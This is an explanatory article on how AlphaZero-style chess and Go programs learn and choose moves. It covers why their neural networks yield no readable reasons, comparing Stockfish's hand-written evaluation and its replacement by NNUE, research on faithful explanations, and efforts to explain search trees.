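# Implicit and explicit strategy in AlphaZero-style game programs: why their networks give no readable reasons

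## How an AlphaZero-style program learns and chooses a move

AlphaZero is a computer program that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) far better than any person. DeepMind, a London research company owned by Google, presented it in December 2017. Earlier chess programs relied on rules and scoring formulas that people had written. AlphaZero instead learned by playing millions of games against itself and adjusting the weights of a neural network, which are the numbers that determine what the network computes. These millions of weights contain everything the program has learned about good play, but they include no rules or sentences that explain why it preferred one move to another. Researchers have since tried to recover the reasons from the weights, with partial success.

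The method grew out of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, then one of the top Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid and try to surround territory. AlphaGo first learned from about 30 million moves by strong human players (Dean, 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*). AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, learned only by playing against itself, and AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi.

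### The network

At the centre of the program is a single function:

(p, v) = f(s)

The network takes a position s and returns a policy and a value. The policy, p, is a list of probabilities, one for each move. The value, v, estimates the game's result for the side to move, from −1 (a certain loss) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a certain win). Because one network produces both, it is usually called a policy-value network.

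The network's input is a bare description of the board. For chess, it is a stack of 119 grids, each 8 by 8 like the board. Six grids mark where the side to move has its pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queens and king, with a 1 on each occupied square and a 0 elsewhere. Six more do the same for the opponent, and two record whether the position has occurred before. The stack holds these 14 grids for the current position and for each of the seven before it, which makes 112. The last seven grids record whose turn it is, the move number, whether each side may still castle (a joint move of king and rook), and how long the game has gone without progress, which can lead to a draw under the rules.

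The network processes its input through a stack of layers to produce its output. AlphaZero's is a convolutional network, a type then standard for recognising images. It keeps the design that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues used for AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The first layer computes 256 numbers for every square, each a weighted sum of the input numbers on that square and its immediate neighbours, and sets negative results to zero. The next layer does the same to those numbers, so each new number combines 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 old ones. Every second layer also adds back the numbers from two layers earlier, which makes a deep stack easier to train. The smaller version of AlphaGo Zero had 39 such layers and the larger one 79.

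A layer's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular position. With 256 per square, each layer has 16,384 activations for a chessboard. They change with every position, while the weights stay fixed after training. Training, rather than a programmer, determines what each activation stands for, and it produces no record of those meanings.

After the last layer, the network splits into two small branches, one that outputs the value and one that outputs the policy. For chess, the policy covers 4,672 conceivable moves, 73 from each square: 56 in straight or diagonal lines (eight directions, up to seven squares), eight knight's jumps, and nine for a pawn that reaches the far side and becomes something other than a queen. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.

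### One search, step by step

AlphaZero would be a much weaker player if it just played the move with the highest policy probability. When Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues had AlphaGo Zero's network play Go this way, it reached an Elo rating of 3,055. The same network reached 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale means an expected score of about 76%.

The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. The name comes from older programs, which judged a position by playing random games from it to the end; AlphaZero uses its network's value estimate instead. The search builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are moves. For every move in the tree, the program stores three numbers: P, the probability the policy gave the move before any search (its prior); N, the number of times the search has tried the move; and Q, the average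 value of the positions the search reached through it.

In each simulation, the program starts at the root and repeatedly selects a move by a fixed rule until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. It adds this position to the tree and evaluates it with a single run of the network. The policy output gives the priors for the available moves, and the value output gives an evaluation of the position. If the game is over, the program uses the exact result under the rules instead. It then backs the value up by retracing the path to the root, adding 1 to each N and updating each Q with the new value. The value changes sign at each level because a position that is good for White is bad for Black. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move it played.

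Everything therefore hangs on the selection rule. In the notation of Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*, a short guide by the developers of an open-source successor, the program follows the move with the highest

Q + c · P · √N_total / (1 + N)

where N_total is the number of visits to the position from which the move starts, and c is a constant that sets how adventurous the search is. Q rewards moves that have turned out well so far. The second part favours moves that the policy likes and that the search has neglected, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move.

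In an invented example, a position has three legal moves, the search has visited them 100 times in all, and c is 1.5. The square root of 100 is 10, so the second part for move A is 1.5 × 0.60 × 10 / 71, or about 0.127.

| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average value Q | Second part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.127 | 0.227 |
| B | 0.30 | 24 | 0.05 | 0.180 | 0.230 |
| C | 0.10 | 6 | 0.04 | 0.214 | 0.254 |

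The next simulation goes to C because it has had only six visits, even though its prior and average are the lowest. If the network then returns a value of −0.45 for the new position, counted from the chooser's side, C's average drops to −0.03, its total falls to about 0.16, and the following simulation goes to B. A value of +0.60 would instead raise C's average to 0.12, above A's, and C would get the next visit as well. The search can therefore come to favor a move that the policy underrated, provided the move's prior is large enough for it to get the first few visits.

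A move that the search has never tried has no average yet. According to the primer, AlphaZero uses 0, the value of a draw, in its place. In a lost position, this makes every untried move look better than the ones already examined, so the search divides its effort among too many moves. Leela instead takes the value of the parent position and subtracts an amount from it, assuming that moves with low priors are probably worse than those already explored.

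After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits, which in the example is A. The visit count is more reliable than Q, which can be high after three lucky visits.

### Self-play and the loss

Training begins with random weights, so the program plays badly at first. It plays both sides and runs a full search before each move. To vary the games, it mixes random noise into the priors at the root and picks moves in proportion to their visit counts instead of always choosing the most-visited move. It stores each position s with the proportion of visits each move received, written π. When the game ends, it adds the result z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win for the side to move in s.

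Stored positions then serve as training examples. For each one the program runs the network, compares its two outputs with what the search and the game produced, and computes a single number, the loss, that measures the mismatch:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the game's result, z, and the network's value, v. If the network gave v = 0.10 and the player went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81; after a draw it would be 0.01. Every position in a game gets the same z, including early ones that had little to do with the outcome. A single example is therefore weak evidence of how good a position is, and the value becomes reliable only as an average over a great many games.

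The second term, for the policy, multiplies each move's share of visits by the logarithm of its prior, adds the products and reverses the sign. With the visit shares from the table (0.70, 0.24 and 0.06) and the priors (0.60, 0.30 and 0.10), it comes to 0.785. It would reach its minimum, 0.761, if the priors equalled the visit shares, so training pushes A's prior up and the other two down.

The last term is the sum of the squares of all the weights, θ, multiplied by a small constant c, which is 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero. (This c is unrelated to the one in the selection rule.) The term discourages large weights, which tend to come from memorising particular examples.

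The training procedure calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly that way. A search usually finds better moves than the policy that guided it, so training the policy to match the search's visit shares tends to improve it. The updated network then guides the next searches. AlphaGo Zero tested each new network in 400 games and adopted it only if it won more than 55% of them. AlphaZero skipped this test and always used the latest weights.

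An AlphaZero-style program gets all its new information about what wins from finished games, and its play during training shows this information accumulating. Three hours into training, AlphaGo Zero chased captures greedily, much as human beginners do. At 19 hours, its games showed that it grasped influence, territory and which groups of stones can survive. But it learned ladders, long capturing sequences that people learn among their first lessons, only much later. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught one did (54% against 49%), yet the self-taught player was beating it within a day. They suggested that AlphaGo Zero's strategy might differ in kind from human play. If so, the vocabulary of human players may not be enough to describe it.

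### What "no human knowledge" covers

DeepMind described AlphaZero as starting with no knowledge of the game except its rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists what the designers supplied, which is more than that description suggests. The program has a perfect copy of the rules, which it uses to generate the positions in its search, recognise the end of a game and score it. Its input grids and move list are laid out to match the board and the ways pieces move. The designers scaled the amount of random noise to the typical number of legal moves, and used the typical length of a game to decide when the program should break off an overlong one as a draw. They also designed the network and the search procedure, and reused search settings they had tuned for AlphaGo Zero.

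AlphaZero had no example games, opening book or table of solved endgames. Its input shows queens and knights on different grids but doesn't include their values, so it had to learn in training that a queen is worth more than a knight. Stockfish, the strongest chess program of the time, had no example games either, but it had an opening book, a table of solved endgames, piece values and a hand-written formula for judging positions. AlphaZero found the common human openings by itself. It also came to value pieces somewhat differently. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) remark in *AlphaZero* that it seems to put less weight on material, the total worth of the pieces on the board, and gives up pieces early for gains that come much later.

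### The matches against Stockfish

AlphaZero's 2017 chess training run took 700,000 steps, each on a batch of 4,096 positions, for a total of about 2.9 billion training examples from 44 million games. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. The run lasted nine hours, and after four hours AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish in test games at one second per move.

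AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. This was a score of 64%, or a lead of about 100 Elo points. It won 25 of the 28 games with the white pieces, which move first. AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions per second, and Stockfish 70 million. The network's evaluations were evidently good enough to make up for searching nearly 900 times fewer positions.

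The Chessprogramming wiki calls the result a tremendous achievement but also notes a possible hardware advantage and criticism of the playing conditions. The conditions do look odd, because both programs had exactly one minute for every move, so Stockfish gained nothing from its ability to spend longer on difficult decisions. Stockfish also had only one gigabyte of memory for storing results to reuse, though it searched about four billion positions per move. DeepMind published only ten of the games.

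A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the full paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, in *Science*, with a new match against Stockfish. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the main championship for chess programs. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew 839. In further matches it beat a development version of Stockfish from January 2018 and a variant with a strong opening book, and it also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

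This answers most of the complaint, though with a smaller margin, since 57.5% is a lead of only about 50 Elo points. The question of hardware stayed open, probably unavoidably. Stockfish could not run on the chips that AlphaZero needed, so no machine existed on which the two could have played on equal terms.

### Leela and KataGo

DeepMind never released AlphaZero's weights, so most later research has used Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, an open-source program that volunteers built on the published method. Anyone can download its networks. Leela differs from AlphaZero in some details. For example, its value output gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and the search uses the win probability minus the loss probability.

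The larger change is that Leela has since moved from convolutional layers to a transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models. A convolutional layer passes information only between neighbouring squares, so a bishop in one corner can affect the numbers in the opposite corner only after seven layers, and such long-range relations matter all the time in chess. The transformer treats each of the 64 squares as a token, as a language model treats a piece of a word. In every layer, each square can draw on any other directly, with weights that depend on the position. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a white rook on c1. One component of the layer picks out the important pieces on the board, another picks out the squares a rook's move away, and together they single out a black knight on c5.

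The design also makes the network easier to study, because each activation belongs to a particular square. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025) examines a network with 15 layers. Each layer has 768 activations for each of the 64 squares, or 49,152 in total.

In matches between full versions of Leela, Monroe and colleagues found that the transformer added more than 100 Elo points over a convolutional network of about the same size. They trained it on stored games from an earlier run of Leela instead of new self-play games. In their first experiments, it made practically no difference whether a convolutional network or a transformer had played those games. What a network learns seems to depend on how strong the program that played the training games was when using search, and hardly at all on that program's type of network.

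With these networks Leela has finished ahead of Stockfish to win several events of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main competition for chess programs, including one cup and two tournaments with about 40 entrants each. But it has lost to Stockfish in the championship's long final matches. In September 2025 Stockfish beat Leela by 36 wins to 21 with 43 draws, according to My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025). Leela missed the next season's final, in which Stockfish defeated a newcomer called Reckless. That was Stockfish's twelfth season title in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. As of April 2026, Leela was among the strongest chess programs but not the strongest. Its defeats are weak evidence about the merits of hand-written strategy, since Stockfish now also evaluates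 positions with a trained network.

The counterpart in Go is KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu released in 2019. It learns by the same loop of search and self-play but is less strict about excluding human knowledge. Its input includes some facts specific to Go, such as which groups of stones are close to capture, and its network also predicts the final score and which player will own each point on the board. KataGo has become the standard public program for Go players who want analysis and for researchers who want to test a superhuman Go network.

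## What makes a strategy explicit or implicit

The version of Stockfish that lost to AlphaZero judged positions with a formula its developers wrote in code. One line gives a bonus to a rook on an open file, a column of the board with no pawns on it. A chess player can read that line, disagree with it, change the bonus and play test games. AlphaZero probably puts its rooks on open files too, since that tends to win games, but nobody can find a rule about rooks by reading its weights.

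Four questions capture the difference. A strategy is explicit if the answer to all of them is yes:

- Does it consist of statements or named terms that a person can read?
- Can a person check it against positions and find out whether it holds?
- Can someone change one part and predict the effect?
- Does the program actually use it to choose moves?

An implicit strategy shows in a system's choices, but the system stores it only as numerical weights. Many real cases fall between explicit and implicit. People most easily forget to ask whether the system uses a written strategy to choose its moves. If DeepMind had packaged AlphaZero with a good chess manual, the manual would have been readable, checkable and easy to edit, but AlphaZero would not have used it to choose its moves.

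An explicit strategy can be complicated or wrong. In Debian's copy of the source code for Stockfish 12, a chess program from 2020, the evaluation file alone is nearly 1,100 lines long. "A bishop is worth more than a rook" is explicit but false, and the mistake is easy to find because someone wrote it down.

Explicit terms don't have to make sense, even to the people who maintain them. An outpost is an advanced square that a player's own pawn protects and that enemy pawns cannot attack. Stockfish 12 gives a knight on an outpost 56 points in the middlegame and 34 in the endgame, in the program's internal units. A knight on an outpost near the edge with little to attack gets what a code comment calls a reduced bonus, −7 in the middlegame and 36 in the endgame. So in the endgame the bad outpost earns slightly more than the good one. The comments don't explain why. The number may well come from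 tuning, since Stockfish's weights were adjusted both manually and automatically, according to Silver and colleagues. The term is still explicit, because anyone can notice the oddity and test another value.

### Faithful explanations

Suppose a commentator says that AlphaZero moved its knight to strengthen its control of the centre. The move may do that, and be good for that reason, even if the network preferred it because of something else. A faithful explanation names what actually produced the decision. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They wrote about programs that process language, but the distinction also applies to game programs. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu, according to which a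 correct argument for an answer is not necessarily an account of how the model reached it.

When people rate explanations, their ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the raters don't know how the model works, or they would not need the explanation. Usefulness is also a poor guide to faithfulness. In an example they invented, a program highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users do better with the highlights because they learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlighted text played no part in the model's decision.

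Researchers use indirect tests of whether an explanation is faithful, and each test has its own assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a simple test based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. In chess, if someone explains a low value for Black by Black's exposed king, then putting a pawn in front of the king should raise the value. If the value hardly changes, that is evidence against the explanation.

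An explanation can pass this kind of test without describing how the model reached its output. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation leads to the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its steps also match the model's internal steps. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rely on the assumption that two models with the same outputs must reason in the same way. Chess programs can violate this assumption. If one program finds a checkmate in six moves by searching and another looks it up in a table, they play the same moves, but a true account of how one chose them is false of the other.

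Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation short enough to read leaves out part of what happened, so it will be wrong for some positions. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that nobody will ever find a strictly faithful explanation, and they recommend asking how faithful an explanation is and for which inputs.

### Stockfish's hand-written formula

In outline, the old evaluation was a weighted sum. Silver and colleagues write it as

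v = φ(s) · w

where φ(s) is a list of features of the position s, such as its material, pawn structure and king safety, and w is the list of their weights. The program multiplied each feature by its weight and added up the results. Here is a toy version for a position in which White has an extra pawn and an exposed king:

| Term | White's advantage, in pawns |
|---|---|
| Material | +1.00 |
| King safety | −0.60 |
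| Mobility | +0.15 |
| Total | +0.55 |

White is ahead by a little more than half a pawn because of its extra pawn, though its exposed king cancels more than half of that pawn's value. Mobility, the freedom of the pieces to move, matters little here, since White would still lead by 0.40 without it. The table can also be used to compare positions that are not on the board. If White could give back the pawn to make the king safe, the total would drop to +0.15, so keeping the pawn scores higher. A player who thinks this reckless can double the king penalty, which changes the original total to −0.05, slightly in Black's favor. These explanations take only arithmetic, and they are faithful because the score is just the sum of these terms.

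The table doesn't show why the penalty for an exposed king should be 0.60 rather than 0.50. It also doesn't explain a move on its own, because Stockfish applied the formula to positions many moves ahead, at the ends of the lines it searched. The formula was reliable only in quiet positions, with no captures or checks pending, so the program first ran a short extra search to resolve those. A full explanation of a move would therefore be a sequence of moves and the table for the final position, both of which a person could read.

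The real code is more complicated than v = φ(s) · w. Nearly every term has one number for the middlegame and another for the endgame, and the program blends the two according to how many pieces remain. For king safety, the code first adds up a danger score from such things as the number of attackers, the checks the opponent could safely give and the weak squares around the king, and subtracts 873 if the opponent has no queen. It then squares the score and divides by 4,096 to get the middlegame penalty, so a danger score of 1,000 gives a penalty of about 244 points and a score of 2,000 gives about 977. One more attacker therefore matters little when the king is safe and a great deal when it is already under attack, which is how a strong player would see it. The difference in mobility also enters the danger score, so changing a mobility bonus changes king safety too. The effect of a change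 is still predictable, but only by running the calculation for a particular position.

Stockfish 12 could print its evaluation as a table of 13 named terms, with columns for White and Black. In most positions, though, it took its score from a neural network and did not use the table. The printout included the table anyway, followed by the network's score and the final score. A user who read the table as the program's reasons would usually have been wrong, even though every entry was readable, checkable and easy to change.

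### How the network replaced it

On 6 August 2020, Stockfish's developers added NNUE, an "efficiently updatable neural network". It is much smaller than AlphaZero's network, and a typical move changes only a few of its inputs, so the program can update part of the previous calculation instead of starting again. This makes it fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. NNUE produces an evaluation but no move probabilities, and Stockfish kept its own search method. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* contrasts the old formula, which experts built from chess concepts, with a network that takes basic inputs and learns from the evaluations of millions of positions.

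In a test of 60,000 fast games, the version of Stockfish with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a gain of 93 Elo points. A second test with more time and eight processor threads showed a gain of 89. The 130 points reported by Doggers in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* are the gain over the whole previous release, which includes other improvements. The network roughly halved the number of positions Stockfish searched per second, according to a copy of the project's wiki in *SF wiki exploration*, but its evaluations were good enough to more than make up for that. The result overturned what had been a reasonable view in 2017, when Silver and colleagues noted that programs with Stockfish's type of search could not compete using neural networks because hand-written formulas were so much faster.

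For a while Stockfish kept both the old formula and the network, using the formula where one side was far ahead in material and speed mattered more than precision. The developers froze the formula's code and hoped it might supply ideas for the network's inputs or for the search. It didn't, and they deleted it in July 2023. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces their reasons. The formula was "probably the best of its class", but it made up about a quarter of Stockfish's code and had become unimportant for the program's strength. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it lowered Stockfish's rating by between 1.7 and 2.4 Elo points. The first release without it was version 16.1, which the Stockfish team described as fully based on neural networks.

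Those two points measure only the formula's small remaining role. Pohl (2025), in *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE*, tested the formula as a complete evaluation by running Stockfish 16 with the network switched off. It scored 3,484 on Pohl's rating list, against 3,779 with the network. Jörg Oster, a participant in the same discussion, objected that the developers had spent years adapting the search to the network, so some of the 295 points came from the search. Another participant supported this objection by noting that the last Stockfish without a network scored 3,470 on the same list, so nearly three years of search improvements had added only 14 points when Stockfish used the hand-written formula. The network's share of the gap is hard to isolate, but the whole gap had clearly grown since 2020.

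When Stockfish removed its classical evaluation formula, some users lost a way to adjust its playing strength, something the developers' tests did not measure. In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023), people discussed how to make the program play at a human level. One contributor explained that with the old formula, users could get the strength they wanted just by switching positional factors on or off. These factors corresponded to ideas that chess teachers have used since the nineteenth century. A network has no separate factors, such as king safety, that users can switch on or off.

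The latest versions go further in the same direction, though people still choose the network's inputs. In 2026, the Stockfish team released version 18, which added inputs that mark threatened pieces, and version 19, which removed the redundant ones and added inputs for pairs of pawns. In the team's tests, version 19 gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18. A chess player can understand what each input represents, but how the network uses them depends on its weights, which far outnumber the named inputs. Version 19 learned from hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong Leela network, so its judgement of positions comes largely from the type of network that first replaced hand-written judgement.

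### Three hard cases

Stockfish's formula and AlphaZero's network are easy to classify, but a formula with a very large number of machine-tuned weights is harder. Silver and colleagues mention one for shogi, by the researchers Kaneko and Hoki, with a million features. A training procedure set its weights so that the program would choose the moves that human experts chose. Related work by the same researchers went into the program that won the 2013 world computer shogi championship.

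In a weighted sum of this size, each term still has a definition, and changing a weight by 0.01 changes the score by exactly 0.01 times the feature. But suppose two features nearly always occur together, and training gives one a weight of +0.30 and the other −0.25. Together they add 0.05, and training could just as well have produced +0.05 and 0. Someone who takes +0.30 as what the first feature is worth learns something false about shogi, even though the program uses that number. Such a strategy is explicit term by term but close to implicit in practice, because nobody can read it as a whole.

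An endgame table gives the correct result for every position it covers, but it gives no reasons. A computer builds it by working backwards from every checkmate until it has the best result for every position with up to six or seven pieces. An entry might be "White to move wins". Anyone can read that entry and check it by looking for a move to a position that the table lists as lost for Black. Changing an entry has a predictable effect, and the program uses the table. The table therefore passes all four tests, but it is an enormous list of particular facts, with no general advice such as "bring the king to the centre first". Each entry can be fully justified by giving a winning reply to every possible defence, but that justification is usually far too long to follow. An explicit account of the program's decision is therefore faithful, but not necessarily short or general enough to teach anyone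 how to play.

Strong chess players often reject a move at a glance and look for the reasons afterwards. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in the 1940s that there is nothing second-rate about this. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, he wrote that an intelligent performance need include no "shadow-act" of contemplating rules. Considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly, so if every intelligent act required considering a rule first, considering that rule intelligently would require considering another, and nobody could ever start. Being able to recite the rules of chess doesn't make someone able to play, and a good player may be unable to state the principles behind a good move.

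Intellectualist philosophers disagree, holding that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge of facts, which the player may grasp without rehearsing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* objects that this reply assumes the inner representations that Ryle was questioning. If the intellectualists are right, the grandmaster's feel for a position contains propositions that someone might one day write down. Ryle's argument shows only that skilled play does not have to begin with stated rules, not that nobody could state any afterwards.

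Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was recognising a face among thousands without being able to say how. People rely on many small details at once without attending to them. A grandmaster's sense that a position is "bad for the bishops" may be of this kind. The phrase is sincere and other players find it helpful, but it may not accurately describe what prompted the judgement.

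By the four tests, the grandmaster's feel is mostly implicit, like the network's strategy, but researchers can study the two in different ways. They can question a grandmaster, who learned much of the game in words, from books and teachers. The network outputs only numbers, but researchers can inspect every weight and activation and run it on a million altered versions of one position, neither of which is possible with a grandmaster's brain.

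### The argument that the reasons are unavailable

The case for calling AlphaZero-style programs opaque has four premises:

1. The program's strategy exists only as weights.
2. Training does not reward readability.
3. The search tree rests on values that come without an explanation.
4. Nobody can read the network's activations well enough to recover its reasons.

Therefore, the reasons for the program's moves are unavailable.

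Few people would dispute premise 1, though the rules of the game and the search procedure are written in ordinary, readable code. But the same search procedure works for Go and shogi too, so it contains no judgement specific to chess.

Premise 2 follows from the loss, since none of its three terms depends on whether a person can understand the network. But training doesn't penalise readability either. Because an exposed king loses games, a network that predicts results well may develop activations that track exposed kings, and a researcher may be able to find them. Premise 2 is therefore a reason not to expect training to produce readable reasons automatically, but it is not by itself a reason to think there are none.

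People can disagree about how strongly premise 3 supports the argument. When a line in the tree ends in checkmate, the line itself is the reason for the move. Most lines stop long before that, at a position the network scores with a number such as +0.30. The old Stockfish could have printed its table for that position. The disagreement is over how many decisions the lines explain without such a table, and how many depend on the bare numbers.

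The argument also has a gap, because even if all four premises were true, someone might learn the reasons from the program's behaviour, by removing a pawn or moving a king and watching how the value and the policy change. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* recommends this kind of prediction test, which requires no access to the activations. Because the test compares only inputs and outputs, it can establish behavioural faithfulness at most. If that is enough for an opponent of the argument, they can reject its conclusion without disputing any premise. To show that we can learn the steps the network actually went through, they would have to dispute premise 4.

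Researchers dispute premise 4 the most, and whether it is true depends largely on what counts as "well enough". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of attempts to explain neural networks by their internal workings, offers criteria that make the question more precise. If a researcher claims that certain activations represent king safety, changing them should change the output as the claim predicts and leave unrelated behaviour alone. The claim should also account for a good part of the network's behaviour, hold up after retraining from a different random start, and be understandable and useful to people. A reading can meet some of these criteria and not others, and it can succeed for one concept or group of positions and fail for the next. Premise 4 may therefore be true of only some of the network's reasons.

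## What the search shows and what training keeps of it

When AlphaZero finishes a search, it has a tree of moves with a visit count and an average value for each. A player who asks "what happens if I take the pawn?" can follow the tree from that capture and may find that a knight then attacks the king and queen at once. That line is a faithful but partial explanation, because it lowered the capture's average value and so reduced its visits. According to premise 3 of the argument that the reasons are unavailable, the tree rests on values that come without an explanation. How much that matters for a move depends on where its lines end.

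### Where the lines end

Suppose White can give check with a rook, Black has only two legal replies, and White can checkmate after either one. The search tree then contains a complete reason for giving check, and a reader can verify the replies and the mates from the rules of chess without trusting the network.

The numbers at the top of a search tree can hide such a proof. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Breakthrough, a board game won by reaching the far side. One move won by force in two turns, but its average value was only 0.46 after 204 visits. The paper's program could report the win because it also tracked the best and worst results still possible after each move, which a basic search does not do.

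Quiet moves are harder to explain from a search tree. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game that Leela won as Black against Stockfish. At the critical moment Leela advanced a pawn to b4. The move captured nothing, but it trapped a white rook on b3. The largest network in the paper gives this move a policy of 37% and puts Black's chances at 40.3% for a win, 54.1% for a draw and 5.6% for a loss, a value of about +0.35. A search tree would list plausible continuations, most of them stopping at a position with another such value. A reader could learn from the tree that Black stays better, but not what the advantage consists of.

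Monroe and Chalmers got closer to the reason by removing White's pawn from b2, so that the advance no longer trapped the rook. The value fell to about +0.12, although Black was now a pawn better off, and the policy for the advance fell to 4.8%. This is good behavioural evidence that the trapped rook mattered, and it required no search tree.

Deeper search helps only if its lines reach a position whose result the rules decide. In another game, Leela reached a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break. Its network put the chance of a draw at 76.3%. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still evaluated its own advantage at +7. Its evaluation stayed above +3 for over 100 moves, and the game ended in a draw. Neither side makes progress in a fortress, so proving the draw from the rules might require lines of fifty moves or more.

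In the old Stockfish, one line of play and one table of named terms were enough to explain a move's score, because the score came from a single position, the last in the principal variation (the sequence of best moves for both sides). AlphaZero instead averages the values of all the positions it reached through a move, which may number in the hundreds. Its network gives each value as a single number. If each value were a sum of named terms, one could average the terms too and still explain the score, reporting for example that king safety contributed +0.40 and mobility −0.10.

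### Turning trees into explanations

Several groups have tried to turn search trees into sentences. Kowalski and colleagues built an explainer for Ludii, a system with more than 1,400 games, that uses no game-specific knowledge. It works well when the search has proved a win. For a quiet move in a small version of shogi, it reported that the position was "slightly advantageous", with an estimated win probability of 67.74%. That percentage is just the move's average value, 0.3548, rescaled. Kowalski and colleagues concede that a search tree yields fairly little information, most of it hard to put into readable form.

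The most successful attempt, *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024), explains a search that assigns public transport passengers to vehicles. If a dispatcher asks, for example, why a passenger did not get a closer vehicle, the program turns the question into logical conditions, such as "in every future state, the vehicle has no more passengers than seats", and checks them throughout the search tree. It can then answer that the passenger may arrive 19 to 27 minutes late because the vehicle has about four other stops to make first. If the search barely explored the alternative, the program extends the tree from that point before answering.

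In one study, 82 participants rated these explanations above both a map and a picture of the search tree for understandability, satisfaction, completeness and help in judging reliability. About 60% of them knew at least the basics of the search method, but the picture of the tree did not become much clearer over five scenarios. Ratings measure how plausible an explanation seems, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned, but the content of each explanation here also came from a check of the tree.

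Later versions use language models so that people can ask questions in their own words. *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) kept the logical checks, and its system scored 72% on an automatic measure of factual consistency, against 42% for the language model GPT-4o on its own. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) dropped the logic and used a language model to explain the recorded statistics. In a test on a small game about crossing slippery ice without falling into a hole, 15 of 21 answers mentioned all the key evidence. The paper's sample answer justifies a move to the left by its average value of −0.733. It also gives the risk of moving down as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in the next.

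The transport explanations work because every position in the tree includes arrival times and free seats as named quantities. A chess position in AlphaZero's tree has only the board and the network's outputs. Software can describe the board and repeat the outputs, but the tree doesn't contain the reason the network output +0.35 rather than 0. Premise 3 therefore holds for quiet moves but not for forced ones.

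### What a training example leaves out

During self-play, AlphaZero keeps even less than the tree contains. Here is an invented position with three legal moves, after 800 simulations:

| Move | Policy before search | Average value | Visits | Target | Policy minus target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | −0.10 | 80 | 0.10 | +0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | +0.20 | 640 | 0.80 | −0.50 |
| C | 0.10 | +0.17 | 80 | 0.10 | 0 |

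The target is each move's share of the visits. The last column is the gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the correction. It takes this simple form because of how the network produces its policy. It first computes a score x for each move and then converts the scores into probabilities:

p_A = e^(x_A) / (e^(x_A) + e^(x_B) + e^(x_C))

With this conversion and AlphaZero's policy loss, the loss changes with a move's score at a rate of p − π, the policy minus the target. Training therefore lowers A's score, raises B's by the same amount and leaves C's alone. If training could change the scores directly, a step of half the gradient would turn the policy into roughly 0.49, 0.40 and 0.10. But it can only change the weights, which all positions share.

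The policy learns only these three numbers from the 800 simulations. Suppose move A captures a pawn with the queen. In one tree the opponent refutes it by trapping the queen, and in another by attacking the king it left behind. If the two refutations lower A's average equally, both trees can end with 80, 640 and 80 visits. The training target is then the same, so every weight gets the same correction. The training example doesn't contain the refutation, which a person could have read in the tree.

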